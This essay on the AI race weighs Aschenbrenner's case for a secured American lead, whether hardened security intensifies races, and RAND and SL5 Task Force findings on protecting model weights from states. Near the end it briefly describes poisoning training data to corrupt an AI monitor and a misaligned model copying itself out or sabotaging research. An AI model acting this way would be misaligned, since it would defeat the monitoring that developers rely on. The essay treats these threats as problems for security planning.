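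Aschenbrenner also treats waiting as a real option here, though he dismisses an indefinite pause elsewhere. As he describes it, pressing ahead hands the system to the rival, while waiting only puts the lead at risk. Waiting therefore looks like the better choice, unless the rival is close enough behind through its own efforts to overtake during the delay. He fears that China will be close behind, but largely because he expects it to steal the algorithms, which security is also supposed to prevent.

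The two camps' remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. A country has a system that its rivals lack only once it has both built and secured it, so the later of those two dates matters. Suppose security will take four years. If steady development would reach AGI in four years and racing would reach it in three, racing gains nothing, because the country must either wait a year for security or leave the system exposed to theft. If security takes only two years, racing gains the full year. Aschenbrenner advises starting security work early to make the second case possible. But racing makes that harder, because it leaves less time to finish the work before AGI arrives. He also expects each leap in capability to alert China's leaders to what is at stake, so faster progress would bring the full force of their espionage sooner.

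Suppose again that a lasting lead is worth 10, that the added danger subtracts 6, and that the rival would hold back if the leader did. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of theft is below 40%. A government project that cut the chance to single digits would easily meet this condition, but a private effort that still left China likely to steal the model would not. For the reasons given earlier, if the rival would race in any case, the fear of falling behind can justify racing even with a high chance of theft. That argument is different from Aschenbrenner's.

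In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. (Alignment means making a model do what its developers intend.) Freedom Bunker reports that the work includes hardening security around the new model's weights, that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race this close.

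If every American laboratory waited six weeks, the country would lose between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. But Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, so Anthropic's delay sets the company back a good deal but barely slows the United States. The delay shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down for security, though six weeks is far shorter than the years Aschenbrenner thinks state-proof security needs.

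### What other advocates say about theft

Aschenbrenner centres the case for staying ahead on protection against theft. He wrote that protecting algorithmic secrets mattered much more than export controls, and that failing to protect them was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Most later advocates centre it on chips instead. Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic at a Senate hearing in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

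These positions disagree about whether chips or algorithms matter most, and the answer changes what a leader should do. If chips are the limit, a thief can do little with what it steals, so the case for staying ahead holds even with fairly weak security. If algorithms are the limit, export controls protect very little without security. Both positions might be right at different times, since a shortage of chips matters most when a country wants to run millions of copies of a model.

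In a 2026 paper on what the competition might look like in 2028, Anthropic says the task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". According to The Decoder's summary of the paper, Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, using American chips in foreign data centres, and distilling American models through thousands of fake accounts. None of these methods requires breaking into a laboratory. In a separate statement on models with published weights, Anthropic argues that distillation cannot let China catch up but can bring it to within a few months. If that is right, a laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still keep only a few months' lead, unless it also controlled who used its models.

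In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that American law require companies with advanced models to meet strong security standards for their weights, work with the government against major threat actors, and hire people to attack their systems as a test. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic's legislative framework also covers the companies' infrastructure and would give the authorities power to block risky models. This would deal with the tragedy of the commons, since every large developer would bear the cost of security.

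These proposals appear in the essay's part on public safety, alongside rules for testing models. In the part on keeping democracies ahead of autocracies, Amodei does not mention model theft. He writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and he returns to his plan for a coalition of democracies, adding cooperation on defence. But if Aschenbrenner is right that every machine holding the weights needs the same security, a coalition that runs its best models in many countries would have many more data centres to protect.

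His later essays connect the two subjects more closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks developers to slow the improvement of their models, and claims that they could do so without giving up America's lead if they coordinated. He also calls for tighter security, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. The columnist sees an unresolved tension in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two are compatible if the measures slow China by more than pacing slows America, in which case security lets America slow down without losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again argues for going slowly enough to be safe, but rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build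 AI first.

American officials talk mainly about winning. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down because the country cannot risk losing its lead, and quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In these statements, as in David Sacks's remark that every month counts, officials present slowness as the danger and do not mention theft. The government's actions are closer to Aschenbrenner's worry, since prosecutors have brought cases over stolen AI secrets and three agencies have warned companies about distillation.

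Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken about safety more than rivalry. Kumari reports that he named two main risks: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. Kumari also reports that he said safety techniques must stay ahead of what models can do. Theft matters to this view too, because OpenAI's precautions would not bind anyone who ran a stolen copy of its model.

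### Whether it is the only viable strategy

Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies "the main—perhaps the only—hope". In *V. Parting Thoughts* of Situational Awareness, he writes that American leadership is realistically the only path to safe AGI, and in his essay on the government project, he calls that project the only sane option. He reaches these conclusions by ruling out the alternatives, so they are only as strong as his reasons for ruling each one out.

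Aschenbrenner's reasons against racing without security are strong. He also thinks treaties have a slim chance, a judgement that needs separate examination. He offers much less against a pause. He writes that calls to pause AI indefinitely are "clearly not the way", and that America "can't simply 'pause'" because it must lead. This is some reason to reject an indefinite halt, but it doesn't rule out Amodei's proposal to slow down while staying ahead, or a delay until the laboratories are secure, which Aschenbrenner lists as one of the two choices facing an unprepared leader. He would allow something similar, since he wants to be able to use part of the lead for safety.

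Aschenbrenner argues that racing requires hardened security, but a country can also harden its security without racing. A country that had decided to go slowly would still want to keep its models from terrorists and rival states, and it would have more time to build the defences. So the strong case for security is not by itself a case for speed. And an actor that accepts a 10% slowdown for security is hardly racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, in which a racer avoids whatever would slow it down. Aschenbrenner's position is better described as a case for keeping a long lead, partly by being fast and partly by keeping the results from rivals.

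Calling this strategy "viable" also implies that it would work, which does not follow from the failure of every other strategy. Aschenbrenner is less sure that it would work than his tone suggests. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he allows that perhaps nobody is up for the task. He defends the project as the best of a bad set of options.

The United States had also not taken up this option by the end of November 2026. Private companies were still building the frontier models, and Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules. If Aschenbrenner is right that companies cannot keep out a state that makes stealing their weights its top priority, the country was still heading for the choice he warned about.

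## The case that strong security could worsen the race

A few writers think better security could make the race worse, because the ease of theft may be holding it back. Security makes winning more valuable and losing more harmful, so both sides have more reason to hurry. A rival that cannot see inside the leader's laboratories may also assume the worst, and if it cannot copy the technology, it may turn to sabotage or force. Neither Aschenbrenner, who wants to prevent theft, nor Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who count it as a reason not to race, ask whether better security could make the race worse.

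Most of these writers make the case in forum posts and comments. They have to reason from incentives because no AI developer is thought to have reached the level of security in question.

### Higher stakes for both sides

Theft shrinks both the gain from winning the race and the loss from coming second, so stronger security increases both. Suppose again that sole possession of the system gives the winner a gain of 10 and the loser a loss of 10, and that a successful theft cancels both. A country's stake in the race is then the gain it expects if it wins plus the loss it expects if it loses. Say a thief succeeds 80% of the time against weak security and 10% of the time against hardened security.

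| Who has hardened security | America's stake | China's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| America only | 9 + 2 = 11 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Both countries | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

If racing decides who wins, and the danger it adds amounts to a loss of 6, neither country should race while both have weak security, but both should race once America secures its labs. China's stake in winning rises as much as America's, even though China has changed nothing, because it now loses more by coming second.

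A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, in a thread started by the pseudonymous AI policy writer tlevin, puts this in terms of moats, the barriers that stop competitors from copying a product. The commenter writes that a leader "might be a lot less tempted to make a mad sprint" if its opponents could catch up almost immediately. Better moats might therefore bring AGI sooner.

If this effect were strong today, companies with poor security should struggle to raise money. But private investors have put large sums into American laboratories that are by most accounts easy targets for a state. A likely reason, given by another commenter in the thread, is that companies develop powerful models mainly to sell them, and the possibility of theft does little to discourage them. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model does not usually take the company's customers.

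A government that wants a lead over a particular rival has much more to lose from a theft by that rival than a company does. The incentive argument therefore applies little to the present race between companies, but it matters a good deal for the government project Aschenbrenner wants. He proposes to put the state in charge and make theft hard, and both changes strengthen the effect.

### Fear of what a rival might have

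The thread began with a short post by tlevin that reduced policy on catastrophic AI risk to two requirements, transparency and security. In tlevin's view, if a company has a model that could lead to abilities far beyond human level within about a year, the public should know it exists and outside researchers should be able to test it. Nobody should be able to steal it, because theft would put several actors under enormous pressure to rush.

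A user called habryka doubted the second requirement. He thought that a race gets worse when a country fears that its competitor has a decisive model and cannot steal the model to find out. He guessed that the best stable arrangement would let major nations use one another's models, but said he did not know whether hardening models against theft would make racing better or worse on balance.

A later comment illustrates the reasoning with two countries that have equal nuclear arsenals, where each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is substantially ahead. Their estimates may be right on average, but if being behind would be a disaster, each builds more weapons to guard against that 30% chance. The other notices and builds more too, and the cycle repeats. If the two could count each other's weapons, they could stay level without this buildup.

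Leaks can provide some of this information. In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner complained that people could learn AI secrets without a dramatic spy operation, just by going to a San Francisco party or looking through office windows. If he was right, China could also learn this way roughly how far the Americans had got. A lockdown would cut off that knowledge along with the secrets.

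*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how much it matters what competitors can see. Two firms each advance at a constant speed until they stop for good. As the more advanced firm goes further, the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits rises or stays the same. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% against a rival that stood still, with a 3% chance of disaster. The firm stops because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, the first to stop gains nothing by it, and in some outcomes both race until the disaster happens.

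In an extension of the model, a firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, the firms always race to disaster. If it is moderate, more transparency can at first do harm. When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, they lose little by waiting for it to stop first, so each prefers to go second, and an agreement to stop early can collapse. Stopping together becomes stable again only when the news arrives faster still.

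This is good support for transparency but weaker support for poor security. Each firm in the model needs to know whether the other has stopped, and finding out doesn't give it the other's technology. A thief who copies a model's weights learns what the owner had that day, but would need a steady source inside the company to learn whether the owner has continued since.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, comes closer to suggesting that theft itself could help. In its economic model, firms can slow down and speed up again. In the pattern of behaviour that keeps risk down, the leader pauses at some distance past the safe level, while a firm that is behind races until it has caught up. A firm that had copied the leader's AI model would already have caught up, so theft might bring a joint pause sooner. But the economic model does not include theft, and a stolen copy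 could also help the thief overtake the leader.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a practical lesson from Fudenberg and Koh's first model in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He writes that slowing down would require companies to share information about the state of their AI development, and would require tools for checking that information and the companies' promises to slow. He compares this to nuclear arms control.

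### The espionage dilemma

A rival that cannot copy the leader's system might decide to stop it from being built. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue this from two assumptions that they attribute to advocates of racing. The first is that artificial superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival, because the finished system could disable the rival's nuclear deterrent.

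They conclude that adversaries may keep pace with an American project through espionage, and that if espionage fails, the project may provoke military intervention.

History offers some support for the claim that espionage would work. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They think perfect security is impossible because people make mistakes, take bribes, give in to extortion or act on their convictions. It is less certain that a rival would then keep pace. Katzke and Futerman write that stolen weights would cancel "some of the lead", and a thief with a fifth or a sixteenth of America's computing power might remain well behind and still have reason to be afraid.

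Katzke and Futerman think that if espionage failed, the rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope the war stayed limited. Suppose the rival rates the harm from American domination at 10 and the expected harm from a limited strike at 5, allowing for failure and retaliation. If its spies have an 80% chance of removing America's advantage, the expected harm from waiting is 2, so it waits. At a 10% chance, the expected harm is 9, so it strikes.

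The outcome depends on the figure of 5, and nobody knows what it should be. Katzke and Futerman grant that a full nuclear response from America would threaten the attacker as gravely as American superintelligence would. A strike is therefore rational only for a government that expects America to hold back and can hit enough of the project to remove the lead. They cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. This shows that players find military action plausible, but not that governments would take it. The Manhattan Project offers no evidence either way, because the Soviet spies succeeded and nobody learned what Moscow would have done if they had failed.

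Strong security could also make an attack easier. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security to concentrate development in a few places, which a rival could destroy in a single operation. A government could defend these sites more heavily, but it would then be preparing for the war the project was supposed to make unnecessary.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the dilemma and reject each:

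- The adversaries might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing to build it, and America has no reason to race them.
- America might hide how far its project had got. They think this unlikely, because a rival could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think its own chance of winning good enough that it would not risk an attack. The race would then be very close, and America would have none of the spare time for safety that advocates give as a reason for racing.

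The second and third of these weaken habryka's argument as well as Aschenbrenner's. Seeing inside a rival's project is reassuring when the two countries are roughly level, but when the leader is months from a decisive advantage, the other country learns that it must act and by what date. A developer that guarded its weights well and its plans badly might be in the worst position of all, since a rival's spies could report the approaching danger but do nothing to remove it. Some strategists would make the threat of sabotage a deliberate policy of deterrence.

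The dilemma applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who expects a lead to bring prosperity or a few months for safety work, rather than domination, can consistently reply that China would have no reason to start a war over it. But that reply gives up the claim that a lead would be decisive, and that claim is why the race looks so urgent. Aschenbrenner cannot reply this way because he expects superintelligence to decide wars.

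### When strong security arrives

A commenter in tlevin's thread rejects the choice between a world with security and a world without it. In this commenter's view, what matters is when extreme security arrives, because companies will build powerful models for commercial reasons in the meantime. The comment describes one way that events could go:

1. A company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research about ten times faster.
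2. China steals it at once.
3. The American government then secures the company, so later models are safe from theft.
4. China's research is now much faster too, so the government races to build systems far more intelligent than humans in order to stay ahead.

This combines the worst features of both worlds. In the terms of the table above, the theft has narrowed the gap, and the new security has raised the stakes because whoever wins the next stage will keep what it has won. The commenter thinks that if the security had been ready before the first model, America would have had a larger lead and a stronger negotiating position, and would probably have delayed longer before building vastly superhuman systems. In another commenter's worked example, the theft also takes away most of the leader's time for safety work.

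The commenter doubts that a late start on security would force a pause while engineers installed it, especially if AGI came soon, and thinks any such pause would come at a poor time. It would be better to pause once a company already has AI powerful enough to transform the economy and help with safety, but a pause for security would probably come before that.

The timing reply works only if extreme security is achievable at some point. One participant expects that by default there will be no effective protection against states, because almost everything built on modern computing systems lacks it. Protecting model weights from a state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. If that is right, there may be no later stage at which the weights become safe from theft and the race becomes most intense. There would also be no early stage at which a secure leader could safely slow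 down.

Participants in the thread also object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Stealing a model gives a country that model's capabilities, whereas counting a rival's warheads gives it no new weapons. A model that automates AI research also helps build its successor, while warheads do little to speed up the production of more warheads. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from adding more, but one that steals a powerful model and leaves it idle may fall far behind, so parity gives neither side a reason to stop.

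The defender of the comparison concedes that putting more of the world's resources into AI research with the best available system is very frightening, but expects computing power to matter more than weights or algorithms, which would make AI somewhat more like nuclear weapons. Countries with equal access to the best system would then still be unequal, and each could estimate the gap from the other's chips.

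Smaller actors might also steal models. habryka argued that they could do little with one, since dangerous uses would require hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Another user replied that someone who wanted a biological weapon would need the model only long enough to extract the recipe, at trivial cost. Even if weak security restrains the great powers, it would not restrain a terrorist group.

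### Seeing a model without taking it

If knowing a rival's progress is what calms a race, a country might reveal its own progress and still guard its weights. One commenter suggests giving every major actor limited access to each model through an API, an interface that lets outside users send a model questions and get answers. Rivals could then measure the model's ability without having a copy.

The difficulty is that the rival has to trust the model it is connected to. A country could connect its rival to a weaker model, or deliberately make its best model perform badly. One participant thinks that a rival able to rule this out would get much of the benefit of being able to steal the model. Others in the thread disagree about whether ruling it out is feasible. One expects a good enough system for checking to be possible with considerable effort, or to exist by default because of spies. Another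 suspects that it is hard to build confidence without leaking information.

Open access also lets a rival question a model freely, and so distil it. Access for verification would have to be narrow enough to prevent distillation but wide enough to show what the model can do. Another proposal in the thread is for each state to keep inspectors and security staff permanently inside its own AI companies and to classify what they learn. That would inform the state's own government but would not reassure a foreign one.

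Katzke and Futerman describe the same difficulty using a theory of arms control by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they endanger its security. On this theory, treaties are rare because few weapons allow inspections that do both. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might be an exception, because training it would take enormous data centres that other countries can observe from outside, and a state could keep those separate from the computers that run its military AI. They admit that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. The size of a building is also a poor guide to how capable the model inside it is, which is what habryka's worried government wants to know.

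They argue that checks need not be perfect, and they illustrate this with example payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for building. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth (about 11%), and a weak inspection system could provide that much confidence.

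The payoff of 2 for building alone reflects their view that the builder would risk war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. Anyone less pessimistic would choose a higher number, and hardened security would raise it further because the builder could keep what it had built. With a payoff of 8, each state would need to be at least one-third confident that the other was holding back. A country that hardens its laboratories therefore needs better verification.

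Verified access also works only if the weights are secure. A state that can steal them has little reason to accept restricted access, and the country offering that access cannot enforce the restrictions.

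## Whether AI developers can be secured against a determined state

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on keeping a determined state out of AI labs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone can do this in time. The most detailed public study is still RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, insider-threat specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker.

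The list ranges from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, and armed break-ins. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but open to states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

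Spending more on one defence does not make up for a gap in another, because a state can steal the weights through either a software flaw or a bribed engineer. A state can also try more than once. If it mounts ten operations against one developer, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### What the top two levels require

At RAND's SL4, a company no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It keeps the weights on isolated machines, and physical devices limit how fast data can leave them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. The company also reduces the software and equipment that touch the weights until its staff can check everything that remains, often by hand. It tests employees' integrity occasionally, vets its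 investors, and lets the security team refuse compromises that other departments want.

At SL5, nobody gets near the weights unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. If a system that serves customers breaks down, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault.

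RAND thought companies could make most of the urgent improvements within about a year, such as moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored machines. Measures against the strongest states might take five years, or until 2029 counting from 2024. The estimate covers developing and installing measures that engineers have good reason to think would work, since RAND left out anything that required new research or might prove impossible. RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

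The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working to a similar date. It brings together about 100 engineers and specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) sets out what companies must start on now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. By then, the group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not expect all of them to have done so.

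Chips and buildings take the longest to secure. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to keep other programs out of their memory, and the makers of commercial AI chips don't promise protection against physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so AI companies have to persuade chipmakers to add them long before they are needed. The buildings would follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with double-doored entrances and shielding against radio signals.

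The weights would sit in enclaves, each inside a single building. The enclaves would run only approved code and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative workaround, the draft suggests that the sites could synchronise their work once a day by exchanging drives.

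Limiting outgoing data is effective because a model is very large and its answers are small. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicts security levels for the leading American and Chinese companies in AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which the American company closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so that copying a 10-terabyte model would take more than three months. That is about 1.3 megabytes a second, enough for some 300,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes per token. Customers of a small service would hardly notice such a limit, but researchers who move large amounts of data would.

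A limit of this kind also only delays theft, since an intruder who goes unnoticed for three months still gets the whole file. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought companies could limit outgoing data at little cost and prevent a good deal of theft, while others thought limits would not work and would badly damage legitimate use.

Nobody has yet worked out how to let customers use a model protected at SL5, the highest level of protection, so for now a company could reach that level only with a model it keeps to itself. RAND said in 2024 that it was not feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and the draft standard covers only training, research and a company's own use of its models. This is a smaller drawback for the companies the draft is mainly meant for, which are close to automating their own AI research and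 would gain more from using their best model than from selling it.

SL5 does less to prevent sabotage than theft. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that a company can restrict what leaves an isolated network much more easily than what enters it, because training needs large amounts of outside data. An attacker could plant material in that data to corrupt the AI system that monitors a more powerful one. The post argues that once companies have reasonable security, this would be much easier than stealing the weights. According to the draft standard, nobody can reliably detect material planted by a sophisticated attacker. A rival that could no longer copy the leader's system might therefore still be able to sabotage it.

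The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a leading state's priority operations. The paper proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could also protect a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

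The government would own the data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies can't secure AI on their own, but it is much less than the project he wants, because the government could own the secure buildings without taking over the research inside them.

### How much security would slow research

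RAND expects SL4 to require far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the most burdensome measures. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and productivity, since most people who use a model never need to read the weights.

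Protecting algorithmic secrets would disrupt work more than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such secrets. The experts they consulted rated human spying and exploiting carelessness as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. At the top two security levels, a company would have to split its research into sealed compartments, work in shielded rooms, and restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to. The first three levels look much like good corporate practice, and companies could start on them now.

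*Implications of the AI security gap* gives the fullest account of how strict security would affect researchers. They would wait for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool, and they could not take large results out of the secure network. They would hear less about other teams' work. They would also have little freedom to use the newest models as assistants, which would hold them back more as those models approach the ability of human researchers. Safety research might suffer more than other work, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available in many different ways. If a country wants a lead in order to have time for safety work, protecting that lead would use up some of the time gained.

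The post gives no percentage for the slowdown, and Aschenbrenner's 10% was only an illustration. By a rough calculation, a 10% slowdown could result if approval added half a day to each two-day experiment. A team would then complete 20% fewer experiments, but progress would slow by less because it also depends on computing power. If a tenfold increase in researchers' output would make progress three times as fast, progress is proportional to output to the power 0.48. A 20% loss of output then slows progress by about 10%, and a 50% loss by about 28%.

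In the earlier example of a leader with a six-month head start, security was worth a 30% slowdown if the alternative was complete theft. On these assumptions, the leader could lose half its researchers' output and still be better off with security. But the calculation leaves out wasted computing power, and a rule confining training to one building might waste a lot of it.

### Where developers stand

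No company publishes its security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Security*, a talk the research organisation FAR.AI published in May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun some SL4 work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported a roughly similar general belief. *Implications of the AI security gap* estimated in 2025 that companies were at least several years from even a reduced version of RAND's SL5 measures. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force predicts that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

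Companies' own safety policies did not promise this level of protection in 2025.

| Company | Security commitment in 2025 | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest for AI that does AI research almost without humans | At most, a leading state's ordinary operations |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard made up of general principles, with a "Critical" standard to follow | Not specified |
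| Anthropic | Protection against most attackers, with protection against states at a later stage | States that specifically target the company, and some insiders, excluded until that stage |

Nevo finds it telling that DeepMind planned only SL2 security for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, since that level does not stop organised criminals or disloyal employees. OpenAI made no concrete security commitment even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Anthropic promised to stop state-level theft eventually but had not said how.

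All three companies also left themselves room to do less if a competitor built a similar model with weaker safeguards, so a company that falls behind could cite a careless rival as a reason to relax its own security. Policies of this kind change often. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such measures are still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of them into law.

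Companies spend too little on security partly because of competition, but also because much of the harm from weak security falls on others, as Nevo points out. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company also can't easily prove how secure it is, so each has some reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners.

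Progress since 2024 looks slow. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranked what the field most needed, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold weights came eighth, both of which RAND had recommended two years earlier. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which suggests that these experts did not expect defences alone to be enough.

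These studies are less independent of one another than they look. Nevo also co-wrote the agenda and RAND's report on algorithmic secrets. The agenda discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the agenda's recommendations. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft, though they do not necessarily endorse it. They and the other contributors probably know the laboratories' defences better than outsiders do, but security specialists are likely to think security needs more attention and money.

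### Why so few thefts are public

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights by December 2025, but there have been leaks. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, and cites reports about LLaMA and a model that leaked from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These cases show that nobody can recall a leaked model, but they are little evidence of whether a spy agency could break into a company that was trying to stop it.

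State attackers who get into a network usually stay there for years before anyone notices. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low, especially for the best attackers.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights, but this is good evidence that no theft has happened only if thefts usually come to light. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a state has or has not committed such a theft, and that the public would find out about one 10% of the time. The lack of a public case then lowers the probability of a theft only from 50% to 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95). If the public would find out half the time, the probability falls to 33%.

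Attacks on other targets are better evidence of what states can do, and the record is discouraging. RAND's examples of serious breaches include Google, Microsoft, several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. Attackers also infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a company that sells protection against such attacks. But these examples are all successes, since failed operations rarely become public, so they can't show how often a top-priority attack fails.

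Another, less worrying explanation for the lack of cases is that states may not yet have made stealing weights a top priority, particularly while distillation gives them part of a model's ability at much lower risk. This would reassure a company about the past, but the incentive to steal would be strongest once its models can do AI research.

### What AI does for attackers and defenders

Better AI makes each class of attacker more capable, so the same defences can end up protecting against fewer classes. A criminal group with a strong hacking model might be able to do what once took an intelligence agency. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence, mainly from AI companies' own analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real attacks.

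Defenders are also adopting AI, and Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies with AI-powered security management systems rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. But adoption does not guarantee protection, and Nevo expects attackers to benefit first because they can try a new tool on existing weaknesses at once, while defenders have to test it, approve it and install it in systems that must keep running.

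AI could eventually help defenders more with software. A leading laboratory may have up to billions of lines of code, far more than people can check, and AI could search it for flaws or rewrite the unsafe parts. *Implications of the AI security gap* expects AI to help a great deal here, but it also expects companies that replace outside software with their own to be at a disadvantage for at least a couple of years, because few people have used the new software and more of its flaws remain undiscovered.

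AI would probably do least to speed up the slowest parts of reaching SL5. It can find a software bug in minutes, but it can't construct a secure building or make an employee refuse a bribe. So even if AI gave defenders the advantage in software, a company that had not started on its buildings, chips and staff vetting would still have to wait for them.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also counts a misaligned AI model as a kind of disloyal insider if it tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotages research. Many of the defences against foreign spies would help against such a model too, although the standard's first draft has no measures aimed specifically at this threat.

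### Secure in time, too late or never

Whether developers can become secure in time depends on how quickly both security and AI advance. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says SL5 could be possible in 2028 or 2029 if work on the slowest parts starts now. It also notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Amodei thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor. If these forecasts are right, developers will reach SL5 at about the same time as they build the models it should protect, or up to a couple of years later.

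The optimistic view becomes more plausible if automated research takes longer than the companies expect, or if less than full SL5 is enough. A company could concentrate on securing one model used only by its own staff, and strict limits on outgoing data might protect that model before the company reaches full SL5. A few of RAND's experts thought that even SL3 measures would stop every class of attacker, but most did not. The range of opinion suggests that nobody knows exactly how much security is enough.

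At the other end of that range, some of the experts claimed that no system could be a significant obstacle to a leading state's priority operation. The successful attacks on intelligence agencies support this view, as does the draft standard, which leaves open whether any long-distance connection between sites can be made safe. Public evidence can't settle the matter, because the relevant operations are secret. But a defence can be useful even if it only delays a theft. A one-year delay lets the leader keep its lead for another year, unless the thief started a year earlier, which a state that expected powerful AI would have good reason to do.

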